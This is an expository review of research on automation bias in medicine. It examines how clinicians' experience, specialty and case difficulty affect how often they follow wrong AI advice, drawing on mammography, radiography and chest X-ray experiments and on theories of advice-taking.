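# Clinical experience, specialty and case difficulty: who is swayed by wrong decision support

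## Decision support, wrong advice and how reliance is measured

Decision support is software that gives a clinician a suggestion about a particular patient, such as a diagnosis, a marked region on a scan or a treatment. It helps in some settings. *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez's (2026) narrative review of AI in diagnosis, cites a Swedish randomised trial in which breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 per 1,000 without it. But all such tools are sometimes wrong, so researchers have asked how often clinicians follow wrong suggestions, and whether decisions change more among trainees or senior doctors, among generalists or specialists, and on easy or hard cases.

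In a hypothetical case, a resident (a doctor still in specialist training) and a consultant (a fully trained specialist) separately read the same mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. It shows a small mass that later proves to be cancer, but the software shows both doctors the label "benign". The resident had planned to call the patient back for tests but decides not to after seeing the label. The consultant calls her back despite the label.

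One case cannot show that experience protected the consultant. The consultant may distrust all software or may never have looked at the label, and the resident might have wavered on a second look even without software. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need many cases, a record of each reader's judgment without the advice, and control over when the advice is wrong. They usually get that control with planted errors, wrong suggestions inserted deliberately to see who follows them. In a mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the suggestions were incorrect. He grades evidence from this kind of simulated reading as a "signal", his term for a finding that still needs confirmation in stronger designs.

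### Forms of advice and two kinds of error

In the mammogram case, the tool suggested a category. Most computer-aided detection (CAD) tools instead mark the image and leave the interpretation to the reader. Diagnostic programs often give a ranked list of possible diseases, and language models answer in free text.

The form of the advice matters because it determines what "following the advice" means. If the advice is a single category, a clinician either accepts it or does not. With a ranked list, a clinician can take the third item and ignore the first. A paragraph of free text may contain two sound statements and one false one, and the researcher must judge which of them the clinician accepted. Most of the evidence concerns the simpler forms. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, reviewed 45 studies,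 of which 29 used images or video, 12 written cases and 4 electrocardiograms. Wording also matters. In one of those studies, clinicians agreed with the software more often when its advice was phrased as an instruction than when it was a neutral description of the findings.

Wrong advice can cause commission errors, where the user acts on a wrong suggestion, and omission errors, where the user misses something because the tool did not flag it. Both terms belong to the standard definition of automation bias, the tendency to favour a computer's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own correct judgement. Mosier and colleagues described this bias as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring).

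Omission errors are easy to overlook because nothing appears on the screen. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, a legal article, describes a mammography study in which readers failed to act on abnormalities that the computer had missed. When an image was ambiguous, some readers took the absence of marks as reassurance that the woman did not need recall. Whether a missed cancer counts as an error of omission or commission depends partly on the display. It is an error of commission if the software labelled the cancer "benign" and an error of omission if the CAD screen was blank.

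### Counting changes of mind

Over-reliance means following advice when it is wrong. A clinician who had already made the same mistake can agree with wrong advice without being influenced by it, so the count has to include the first decision. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) gives each case a three-digit code for the first decision, the advice and the final decision, in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The table applies this code to an invented resident who reads 100 mammograms and decides on each one before and after seeing the software's category.

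| Code | First decision | Advice | Final decision | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | right | right | right | 70 | Agreement throughout |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | 6 | Resident keeps a correct decision |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | 4 | Harmful switch |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | 9 | Helpful switch |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | 6 | Resident rejects correct advice |
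| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 5 | Same mistake from the start |

A harmful switch is a change from a correct first decision to an incorrect one after seeing the advice; older papers call it a negative consultation. A helpful switch is the reverse. Two further codes, 110 and 001, cover the rare cases in which clinicians move away from advice they had agreed with. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a precancerous change in the gullet), examiners went from wrong to right after incorrect advice (001) in 0.48% of decisions.

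The resident changed 13 of 100 decisions, a switching rate of 13%. Some researchers divide instead by the number of cases in which the reader and the software initially disagreed. There were 25 such cases, which gives a rate of 52%. Both rates count changes that corrected an error together with changes that introduced one.

The harmful-switch rate can be calculated with three denominators. The resident's four harmful switches are 4% of all 100 cases, 5% of the 80 cases the resident first got right, and 40% of the 10 cases in which a correct first decision was followed by wrong advice. The last rate comes closest to measuring who is swayed, since wrong advice could cause a harmful switch only in those 10 cases. It is also the least stable, because one more switch would raise it to 50%. Campagner and colleagues make the general point that conditional rates like this one rest on fewer observations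 and so have wider margins of error.

Accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, because nine switches were helpful and four were harmful. If a trial reported only this net change, the advice would look successful and readers would not learn that it harmed four patients.

Measuring over-reliance without the first decision gives yet another result. The resident ended up agreeing with the software in 9 of the 15 cases where it was wrong (60%), but in 5 of those 9 the resident had already been wrong before the advice appeared. Simple agreement rates overstate the software's influence in the same way. Across four medical data sets with 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions, Campagner and colleagues found agreement with the software as high as 81%. Their index of influence, which measures how far clinicians moved towards the software between their first and final decisions, never exceeded 0.27.

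They also express automation bias as an odds ratio, the odds of a harmful switch divided by the odds of keeping a correct decision against wrong advice. For the invented resident, that is (4/96) ÷ (6/94), or about 0.65. A value above 1 would mean that the resident abandoned correct decisions after wrong advice more often than they kept them.

Some decisions are numbers, such as a dose or a percentage of tumour cells, and for these researchers use the weight of advice:

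weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees a suggestion of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the clinician ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite an average of about 0.3 in general research on advice-taking, and 0.54 in a study of general practitioners who used software to assess cancer risk. Like the switching rate, the weight doesn't show whether the advice was good, so the same 0.5 can be sensible or harmful.

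### What "experience" stands for

A moderator is a characteristic of the clinician or the case that makes the effect of advice larger or smaller. Researchers have studied experience more than any other moderator, and have used the term to mean at least five different things.

Years in practice are the easiest measure of experience to ask about. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear examination, grouped its participants into medical students and doctors with up to 5, 6 to 10, or at least 11 years of clinical work. Grade records a step in the training system, from student to resident to consultant. Endoscopists often count procedures instead, because doctors learn colonoscopy through practice. Specialty separates dermatologists from general practitioners, who may have practised for just as long but have seen far fewer melanomas. Skill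 can be measured directly as baseline accuracy, the share of cases a clinician gets right unaided.

Years in practice and experience with a specific task often don't match. A consultant of twenty years who reads mammograms one morning a week may have seen fewer of them than a trainee on a breast-imaging fellowship. Jackson and colleagues report that studies defined experts differently, though most used years or level of training. Two studies can therefore have different findings about "experience" without contradicting each other. Senior clinicians also usually start out more accurate, so a gap between grades may reflect starting accuracy more than any other aspect of seniority.

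Familiarity with the software is separate from all five. A newly qualified doctor may have used a tool daily for a year, while a professor may be using it for the first time.

### Three ways to run the experiment

In the first design, clinicians see the image and the advice together from the start, and the researcher compares their accuracy under correct advice, wrong advice and no advice. Many tools work this way in practice, and the design can catch omission errors because the advice is present while the clinician is still searching. It cannot show whether an individual clinician changed their mind, because nobody recorded a first decision, so harm appears only as a difference between averages. In the table's 15 cases with wrong advice, the number of correct answers would drop from 10 to 6, and a researcher could infer roughly four harmful switches without knowing which cases they were.

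In a second design, clinicians make a decision, see the advice, then decide again. This yields the full table, case by case, and lets a researcher relate each switch to the clinician's grade or stated confidence. But clinicians have already searched the whole image when the advice appears, so a lack of marks from the tool can no longer lead them to stop searching early, and someone who has just committed to an answer may defend it. Switching rates from this design may therefore understate how far the same tool would sway the same people in a busy clinic. The order seems to matter, since the one study in Jackson and colleagues' review that compared the two arrangements found that clinicians performed better when they saw the advice before making their own assessment.

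The third design uses separate sessions. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with predictions from an AI system. Half the patches in each session had a time limit. In about 7% of assessments, wrong advice overturned a correct estimate from the first session.

Separate sessions avoid the problem of public commitment and still give an unaided reading of every case. But a pathologist who looks at the same patch twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes give different answers even without advice, and researchers using this design will count some of those changes as harmful switching. A group that read the cases twice without advice would show how often this happens. If trainees are less consistent than consultants, they will also seem more easily swayed, even where the advice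 had no effect on them.

### Experience in the 2012 review and since

A systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), *Automation bias*, shaped much of the clinical study of automation bias. It appeared online in June 2011, and most later authors cite it by its print year, 2012. The reviewers screened 13,821 papers from several research fields and kept 74. The user characteristics they listed as affecting automation bias included cognitive style, trust, confidence, experience with decision support and experience with the specific task. The environmental factors were workload, task complexity and time pressure. The reviewers called all of these "mediators", though statisticians would now mostly call them moderators.

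PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article for patient-safety professionals, reports two opposing findings about experience from the review. Clinicians rely less on technology as they gain experience and confidence in their own decisions. However, growing familiarity with a technology can make them less vigilant, to the point of doubting their own instincts and accepting inaccurate output. The findings conflict less when experience of medicine is treated separately from experience of the tool.

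The clinical evidence was thin. Rosbach and colleagues identify five studies in the review, published between 1999 and 2006, that measured harmful switches in healthcare, with rates from 6% to 11%. Most concerned yes-or-no decisions without images, and they report that none examined how a clinician's characteristics changed the result. The field's beliefs about experience in 2012 were therefore based in good part on work outside medicine. The tools studied were also much older than today's image classifiers and language models.

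Rosbach and colleagues credit a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera with the estimate that wrong advice raises the likelihood of an incorrect clinical decision by 26%, but other summaries credit the 2012 review. If the figure is a relative increase, 20 errors in 100 decisions would become about 25. The estimate is an average over clinicians, so it does not show which of them made the extra errors.

Jackson and colleagues' review, published in a medical informatics journal in 2026 after appearing as a preprint, covers the newer AI tools. Of its 45 studies, 34 examined expertise, more than any other factor. AI assistance improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six, and helped experts more in two. Eleven studies looked at whether clinicians followed the advice. Experts followed it less often than novices in four of them, and the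 other seven showed no clear relationship with expertise, though the review gives references for only three of those seven.

Jackson and colleagues nonetheless conclude that experts are generally less inclined to accept AI recommendations, and that whether this helps or hurts depends on how well the clinician performs compared with the software. The second conclusion follows from arithmetic like that in the table, but only four of the eleven studies support the first. The other seven do not show that experience is irrelevant, because small experiments easily miss real differences. The reviewers required at least 30 participants per study, which would have excluded Rosbach and colleagues' study of 28 pathologists, but half of the included studies still had 86 or fewer.

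Accepting less advice overall is also different from resisting wrong advice, though a clinician who ignores all advice will be credited with both. Thirteen of the 45 studies analysed correct and incorrect advice separately, and the review cites just two, with 265 and 40 participants, in which experts were less likely than non-experts to follow wrong advice.

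## What theories of advice-taking predict about experience and difficulty

Four lines of research predict who will follow wrong advice. Probability theory sets a standard for how much weight advice deserves, and psychologists have measured how much weight people give it. Accounting researchers developed a theory of how professionals come to rely on expert software. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines such as autopilots, offer an explanation based on attention. All four predict that juniors will sometimes follow wrong advice, but their predictions differ for seniors and for hard cases.

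### Weighing advice by its accuracy

A clinician who wants to be right as often as possible should weigh advice by how accurate it is compared with their own judgment. Suppose a case has two diagnoses, A and B, that are equally likely at the outset. A junior doctor who is right 70% of the time chooses A, and a tool that is right 85% of the time suggests B. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the tool is no more likely to be wrong on cases the doctor gets wrong than on other cases.

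The doctor and the tool disagree when only one of them is right. The probability that only the doctor is right is 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.105, and the probability that only the tool is right is 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255. They therefore disagree in 36% of cases, and in those cases the probability that the tool is right is 0.255 ÷ 0.36, or about 71%. The junior should switch to B, even though B will be wrong in about 29% of such disagreements.

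For a senior doctor who is right 90% of the time, the two probabilities are 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135 and 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085, which add up to 0.22. Diagnosis A now has a probability of 0.135 ÷ 0.22, or about 61%. The senior doctor should keep A, but with much less certainty than before, and might reasonably order another test.

Suppose both doctors follow this reasoning for 100 patients. The junior makes about 25 helpful switches and 11 harmful ones, and accuracy rises from 70% to 85%. The senior never switches, stays at 90% and misses eight or nine chances to correct a mistake. If a researcher looked only at cases where the doctor's first decision was right and the advice was wrong, the harmful-switch rate would be 100% for the junior and zero for the senior, and the junior would look gullible despite having reasoned well.

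Experimenters can widen this gap between good reasoning and good results by planting errors. If they describe a tool as 85% accurate but make it wrong half the time, its advice on a two-way choice is no better than a coin toss. A junior clinician who believes the description still has good reason to follow the advice.

The calculation also requires clinicians to know how accurate they and the tool are on cases like the current one. Average accuracy can be a poor guide to a hard case. If the junior's accuracy drops to 60% on hard cases while the tool's stays at 85%, the tool is right in 79% of disagreements. If the tool's accuracy also drops to 60%, it is right in only half. Difficulty is therefore a reason to rely on the tool only when it lowers the doctor's accuracy more than the tool's.

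Doctors and tools may also fail on the same cases, such as a faint tumour on a blurred image. If the junior and the tool are both wrong in 10% of cases, instead of the 4.5% that independent errors would give, they disagree in 25% of cases, and the tool is right in 80% of those. If the senior and the tool are both wrong in 5% of cases, instead of 1.5%, the senior is right in 67% of their disagreements. In both examples, the shared errors strengthen the argument for following the more accurate of the two.

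But when the junior's and the tool's errors overlap in this way, a diagnosis they agree on is right 87% of the time, compared with 93% if their errors were independent. With shared weaknesses, doctors therefore change their minds less often, and the tool more often appears to confirm a mistake the doctor made unaided.

Similar reasoning applies to numbers, such as a dose. If the clinician's and the tool's errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight for the tool's advice depends on the squares of their typical errors. A clinician whose typical error is twice the tool's should give the advice a weight of 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, which psychologists often use as a benchmark. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, points out that even 0.5 is too low when the advisor is an expert.

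### How people weigh advice in experiments

People usually give advice less weight than this standard recommends. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this egocentric discounting. They also found that people quickly form a view of an advisor's reputation, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, tested whether knowledgeable people discount advice more. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw another student's estimate of each date and gave a final answer, with a small payment for accuracy. They gave advice an average weight of 0.27, although the best weight, calculated afterwards from the true dates, would have averaged 0.44. The half of the students whose first answers were more accurate gave advice a weight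 of 0.20, and the other half gave it 0.33.

Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but cannot see the advisor's. Someone who knows more can think of more reasons for their opinion and so holds it more firmly. On this view, a consultant who can name the features that make a mass look suspicious would have more reasons to weigh against a bare label of "benign" than a resident with only a vague impression.

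In a second experiment with 48 participants, the gap widened when the advice was far from the participant's first answer. The more accurate half gave distant advice a weight of 0.17, compared with 0.49 for the less accurate half. The less accurate half also gained more, cutting their average error by 27%, compared with 6% for the more accurate half.

A third experiment, with 76 participants, came closer to testing planted errors. A computer created the advice by adding years to each participant's initial estimate or subtracting years from it, so that half the advice pointed away from the correct answer. When this misleading advice was 70 to 75 years from the initial estimate, the more accurate participants gave it a weight of 0.18 and the less accurate ones 0.34. Across all the advice, however, the difference between the groups was smaller and of borderline statistical significance.

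These groups differed in baseline accuracy, and nobody measured their experience. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, varied experience directly by training people to a low, medium or high level on a task. People took more advice from advisors with more experience than they had, and the amount rose with the gap, which is roughly consistent with rational weighting. Yet even experienced people took some advice from novices, which the researchers interpreted as reluctance to reject help completely.

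In the wider literature, people also give more weight to advice when the advisor seems to be of higher quality. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 people. Participants moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, and 48% when it suggested high quality. No other characteristic in the analysis independently predicted the overall weight given to advice.

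Most of this work used human advisors. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared human and algorithmic advice by giving people the same number under different labels. In one experiment, 202 people guessed how heavy a man was from a photograph. They gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people.

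Logg and colleagues asked 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public to make one visual estimate and three forecasts about business and world events. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from people. Their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm, and about as accurate when it came from people.

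This result is weak evidence about seniority itself. The professionals were older than the public sample, almost all of them were men, and the researchers acknowledge that the groups probably differed in other ways. The tasks also had little in common with diagnosis.

Later writers on task difficulty often cite two experiments by Gino and Moore from 2007. Their paper reported that people gave advice too much weight on hard tasks and too little on easy ones. That evidence is now in doubt. Moore wrote in November 2024 that he had never had access to the raw data, that a replication had failed to confirm the results, and that he was unsure what to think about the paper's claims. His statement appears on Many Co-Authors' *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice*, a web page about the origin of the paper's data.

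*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) provides better support for part of the prediction. In three preregistered online experiments (with plans published in advance), people relied more on algorithmic advice as the task became harder. As the earlier calculation showed, this is sensible if the algorithm handles the difficulty better than the person does.

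### Technology dominance

Arnold and Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance in 1998, when "intelligent" decision aids mostly meant expert systems, programs that stored specialist knowledge. The theory addresses when professionals rely on such aids and when the aid comes to dominate the decision. TheorizeIt, an online catalogue of theories, lists eight propositions for it, and the first four deal with reliance.

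The theory predicts that, among users with low to moderate experience, reliance on an aid falls as experience of the task grows. It also predicts that reliance rises with the complexity of the task. When experience and perceived complexity are both high, it predicts that users will rely on an aid more if they are familiar with it, and more if it has good cognitive fit, meaning that it approaches the problem in much the same way as they do.

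The theory therefore predicts that experts' reliance on the software varies with the difficulty of the case and their familiarity with the tool. A consultant reading an easy X-ray should have little use for the software. The same consultant might rely on it heavily for a rare and confusing case, after years of using a tool whose reasoning feels natural. A consultant with the same medical experience who is using the tool for the first time should rely on it less.

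Familiarity with a specific tool is different from knowing about algorithms in general. In the national security experiment, participants who said they had a better understanding of what an algorithm was took less advice. This does not contradict Arnold and Sutton, because none of those participants had used the algorithm before.

In the theory of technology dominance, reliance on a decision aid can be harmless. The risk comes from mismatched expertise, because a novice using an expert-level aid may be unable to tell that a suggestion is wrong. Sutton, Arnold and Holt's 2022 restatement, *An extension of the theory of technology dominance*, also describes possible long-term damage to users' own decision-making abilities. If that happens, years in practice will become a poorer guide to unaided skill among doctors who have always worked with the software.

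Tests of the theory outside medicine have tended to measure use of an aid, so they provide little evidence about how people respond to wrong advice. In a dissertation, Williams analysed more than 4,900 business transactions from one organisation and found that people relied less on aids with more complex software components. Williams interprets the results as supporting and extending the theory.

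### Attention and monitoring

Unlike the explanations so far, the attention account does not assume that the clinician has looked at the case and formed a view. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of automation bias and of complacency, which means checking an automated system too little. They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

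If a tool is wrong in one case out of 20, a clinician who checks every suggestion will find 19 correct ones for each error. With many patients waiting, the clinician may start to check less carefully and spend the time elsewhere. When the tool is wrong, the clinician may then not examine the relevant part of the image, or may look at it without noticing what it shows.

Expertise offers little protection here, because a consultant cannot apply knowledge to a finding they never noticed. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices show complacency and automation bias, and that simple practice does not remove complacency. Long experience with a reliable tool could even increase the risk, which would fit the 2012 review's finding about familiarity.

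The account predicts the effect of difficulty less directly. On this account, workload matters more than how hard the individual case is, so a busy clinician could miss an error in the advice on an easy case they would have got right without it. A hard case might be checked more carefully, but it could also leave less attention for the next one.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) caution against attributing every such error to complacency. They argue that many may result from the ordinary difficulty of deciding under uncertainty, and that people's use of computer help depends on the details of the case, their own skills and the design of the tool. A reader who examines an ambiguous shadow carefully and then trusts the software has made a judgment, possibly a reasonable one. Final answers alone cannot distinguish that reader from one who never looked, but eye-tracking or reading times can help.

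### Where the predictions differ

Several of the accounts predict that juniors will follow more wrong advice than seniors, so finding that difference does not establish which account is right. Comparing juniors and seniors with the same baseline accuracy is more informative. If both groups weigh advice rationally and know how accurate they are, they should follow wrong advice equally often. Under technology dominance, experience could still matter in this comparison, while the attention account gives little reason to expect a difference between juniors and seniors in the first place.

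Helpful switches can also distinguish seniors who discount all advice from those who weigh it well. Seniors who discount all advice will make few harmful switches but will also miss chances to correct their own errors. Those who weigh advice well should accept it when the tool is more likely to be right than they are, including on kinds of case where their own record is poor.

An experiment's design also affects which theory it can test. If clinicians must record a first decision before seeing the advice, they have little opportunity to be inattentive, so the study might find that senior clinicians resist wrong advice even if the same clinicians would miss the tool's errors in a busy clinic.

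The table sets out what each account predicts when some of the advice is wrong.

| Account | Juniors | Seniors | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational weighting | Follow wrong advice often if the tool is more accurate than they are, but gain overall | Keep their own decision where they are more accurate than the tool | Few switches, because unaided accuracy is high | More switches only if the tool copes better than the clinician |
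| Research on advice-taking | Give advice more weight, including misleading advice | Discount advice, both good and bad | Less weight on advice | More weight on advice, especially from algorithms |
| Technology dominance | Rely more on the tool the less experience they have | Rely less, except on complex cases with a familiar tool that suits their reasoning | Less reliance | More reliance |
| Attention | Miss errors when they stop checking | Miss errors for the same reason | Errors possible even where the clinician would be right alone | No fixed effect, since workload and checking matter more |

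## Junior and senior readers of mammograms and radiographs given wrong advice

Sánchez takes his clearest experimental estimate of automation bias from a mammography study that also compared junior and senior readers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the readers believed was a newly developed AI product. The researchers had simulated the system and planted its errors.

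### Wrong categories on mammograms

Each suggestion was a category from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), which radiologists use to standardize mammogram reports. The charity Breastcancer.org explains the categories in *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* (2023). Category 0 means the radiologist needs more images before deciding. Category 1 means no noticeable abnormality, 2 a benign finding, and 3 a probably benign finding that needs a recheck before the next annual mammogram. Category 4 is a suspicious abnormality, 5 is probably cancer, and 6 is cancer already confirmed by biopsy.

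A BI-RADS category helps doctors decide what to do next, although it is not a diagnosis. If a reader wrongly moves a mammogram from category 2 to 4, the woman may have a biopsy she does not need, while the opposite error may delay the discovery of a cancer.

For the first 10 mammograms, the system always suggested the correct category, which gave readers a reason to trust it. It then suggested the wrong category for 12 of the remaining 40. The table shows the results for each group. The figures for mammography experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

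| Group | Readers | Average mammography experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Readers in every group were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, inexperienced readers put an average of about 2.4 in the right category, moderately experienced readers 3.0 and very experienced readers 5.5. If experience protects readers from wrong suggestions, it therefore appears to protect mainly the most experienced group.

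Part of the reason is that, on any of the reported figures, the "moderately experienced" readers were fairly new to reading mammograms, like the "inexperienced" ones. They had only eight months more mammography experience than the inexperienced readers, while the very experienced readers had almost 11 years. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives longer averages of 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years, presumably for radiology as a whole. Breastcancer.org puts the least experienced group at zero to two months of mammography, which is hard to reconcile with an average of five months.

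Dratsch and colleagues also calculated a "degree of bias", which was higher for readers who followed wrong suggestions more. When the suggested category was too high, the average scores were 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. The inexperienced group's score was significantly higher than each of the others. On this measure, moderately experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions somewhat more than inexperienced readers, although their accuracy was hardly better. The two measures can differ because a reader may reject a wrong category and then choose another wrong one.

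These scores are for suggestions that made a mammogram look more worrying than it was. In a clinic, following them would mainly cause unnecessary tests, so the scores provide little evidence about whether juniors are also easier to persuade to dismiss a cancer they have seen.

Breastcancer.org told patients that the radiologists' experience "didn't matter". That is wrong about the size of the effect, because the most senior readers were right more than twice as often as the most junior ones when the advice was incorrect. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a statement by five radiology societies, more accurately cited the experiment as evidence that even the most experienced readers were susceptible. Dratsch had expected the incorrect advice to affect juniors but was surprised that it also affected senior readers, according to the Radiological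 Society of North America's news article *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

### Were the junior readers gullible?

The inexperienced readers rated the system's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own BI-RADS skills at a median of 2. Dratsch and colleagues suggest that this low confidence may have made them more vulnerable to wrong suggestions. It also makes their behaviour easier to defend, because it is rational to give more weight to a system that seems far more accurate than oneself.

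The experiment's results support that defence. The system was right for 28 of the 40 test mammograms, or 70%. Applying the percentages in the table to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions gives an overall accuracy of about 62% for inexperienced readers, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. The inexperienced and moderately experienced readers would have been more accurate if they had copied every suggestion.

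The average inexperienced reader rejected nearly six correct suggestions and corrected only two or three wrong ones. These readers were poor at telling which suggestions to reject, and were usually mistaken when they disagreed with the system. The very experienced readers rejected about five correct suggestions and corrected between five and six wrong ones, so they were right about as often as they were wrong when they disagreed.

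The experiment cannot establish whether senior readers weigh advice better than junior readers, because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged this limit. The gap between the groups may partly reflect a difference in baseline accuracy.

The falls in the table are also measured between different sets of mammograms. If the 12 with wrong suggestions were harder than the other 28, accuracy would have been lower on them even without advice. This is unlikely to explain all of a 60-point fall, but it could explain some of it.

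The size of the effect is therefore a poor guide to screening practice. Sánchez points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The most senior group also had only five members, who read 60 wrongly labelled mammograms in total. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can sway even senior radiologists, but it gives a less reliable estimate of how much seniority helps.

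### Student and qualified radiographers

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) did record unaided decisions. They compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. Radiographers take X-rays, and in the UK some also write the diagnostic reports. The participants decided whether each of a set of arm and hand X-rays showed an abnormality. They took part between March and November 2021, years before the study was published.

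The wrong advice in this study consisted of real errors made by an image classifier. The researchers had trained the classifier on a large public collection of X-rays. It performed well on test images from that collection but poorly on images from an Australian hospital. It was right on 12 (57%) of the 21 randomly chosen hospital examinations in the study, which is little better than guessing between the two possible answers.

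Each participant received three examinations, which usually contained several images. They judged each image alone and then saw a heat map, a coloured overlay showing which areas had most influenced the classifier. After the last image, they saw the classifier's result for the whole examination and its percentage confidence, then gave a final answer.

When the classifier was wrong, the students' accuracy fell 9.6 percentage points, from 59.0% to 49.4%, and the qualified radiographers' fell 4.3 points, from 68.6% to 64.3%. When the classifier was right, the students gained 13.0 points and the radiographers 14.7. The radiographers seem to have lost less from bad advice while still benefiting from good advice. If they had discounted all the classifier's advice, they should have gained less than the students when it was right.

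Students also reported changing their minds more often after seeing the classifier's result, in 32.7% of cases compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers, a statistically significant difference. The two groups' changes in accuracy differed most on examinations that showed an abnormality. On these, the students' accuracy fell 3.4 points from its unaided level, while the radiographers' rose 16.4 points.

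The gap between the students' 9.6-point fall in accuracy and the radiographers' 4.3-point fall is less certain than it looks. The final percentages are based on only 53 decisions by students and 39 by radiographers, and the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly when the classifier was wrong. Rainey and colleagues also calculated accuracy for each examination and then averaged the results. Pooling the individual decisions instead gives falls of 6.4 points for students and 4.1 for radiographers, which reduces the gap by more than half.

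The "before" and "after" figures also measure slightly different things. The unaided figure comes from judgments of single images, while the final figure comes from judgments of whole examinations, made after participants had seen every view. Extra views alone can improve accuracy. If they did here, the figures understate the harm from wrong verdicts and overstate the benefit of right ones.

Accuracy was low throughout, partly because participants used their own devices, which for 43% was a mobile phone. The students ranged from first-years to those about to qualify, and the qualified staff ranged from those in their first year of work to those with more than 20 years of experience. A comparison of final-year students with newly qualified staff might have found no difference.

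### Lung cancer on chest X-rays

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, deliberately included wrong AI results and also had radiologists read every case without AI. Six radiologists at one centre in Rhode Island, with 1 to 14 years of experience, read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. Half of the X-rays came from patients with lung cancer. The radiologists decided from each X-ray whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan, which gives a more detailed picture.

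The first session had no AI results. In the other three, the radiologists saw "Normal" or "Abnormal" results that a member of the research team had chosen. These were wrong for 12 X-rays, with four cancers labelled normal and eight healthy chests labelled abnormal. This 13% error rate is much closer to that of real products than the 30% in the mammography experiment.

Without AI, the radiologists missed the four cancers that were later labeled "Normal" in 2.7% of readings. When the same radiologists saw the label, they missed these cancers in 20.7% to 33.0% of readings, depending on how the researchers presented the results. The increase strongly suggests that the label led radiologists to switch from correct to incorrect decisions.

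For the eight false alarms, radiologists requested a CT scan in 80.5% to 86.0% of readings with the wrong "Abnormal" label. But they had already requested one in 51.4% of readings without AI, so more than half of these errors would probably have occurred anyway.

How the AI advice was presented affected how much it swayed the radiologists. They missed the most cancers when they believed the AI result would stay in the patient's record and the software drew no box around suspicious areas. With boxes, the share of missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7%. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the abnormal images may have saved the readers effort, leaving them more attention for images the software marked as normal. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice could also have helped.

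These results are for practising radiologists as a group. Bernstein and colleagues did not compare readers with 1 year of experience with those with 14, and the group was too small to support that comparison. They analysed only five of the six readers because one had suspected the study's real purpose. All six also co-authored the paper, though they did not know about the deception while reading.

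Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) studied a larger and more varied group of readers in *Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules*. The group included 20 thoracic (chest) radiologists with 5 to 18 years of experience and 10 residents with 2 to 3 years. All of them first read 120 chest X-rays, half from patients with lung cancer, without help. The researchers then divided the readers into two groups of equal ability. In a second session, one group used a more accurate AI model and the other used a less accurate one, and none of the readers knew there were two models.

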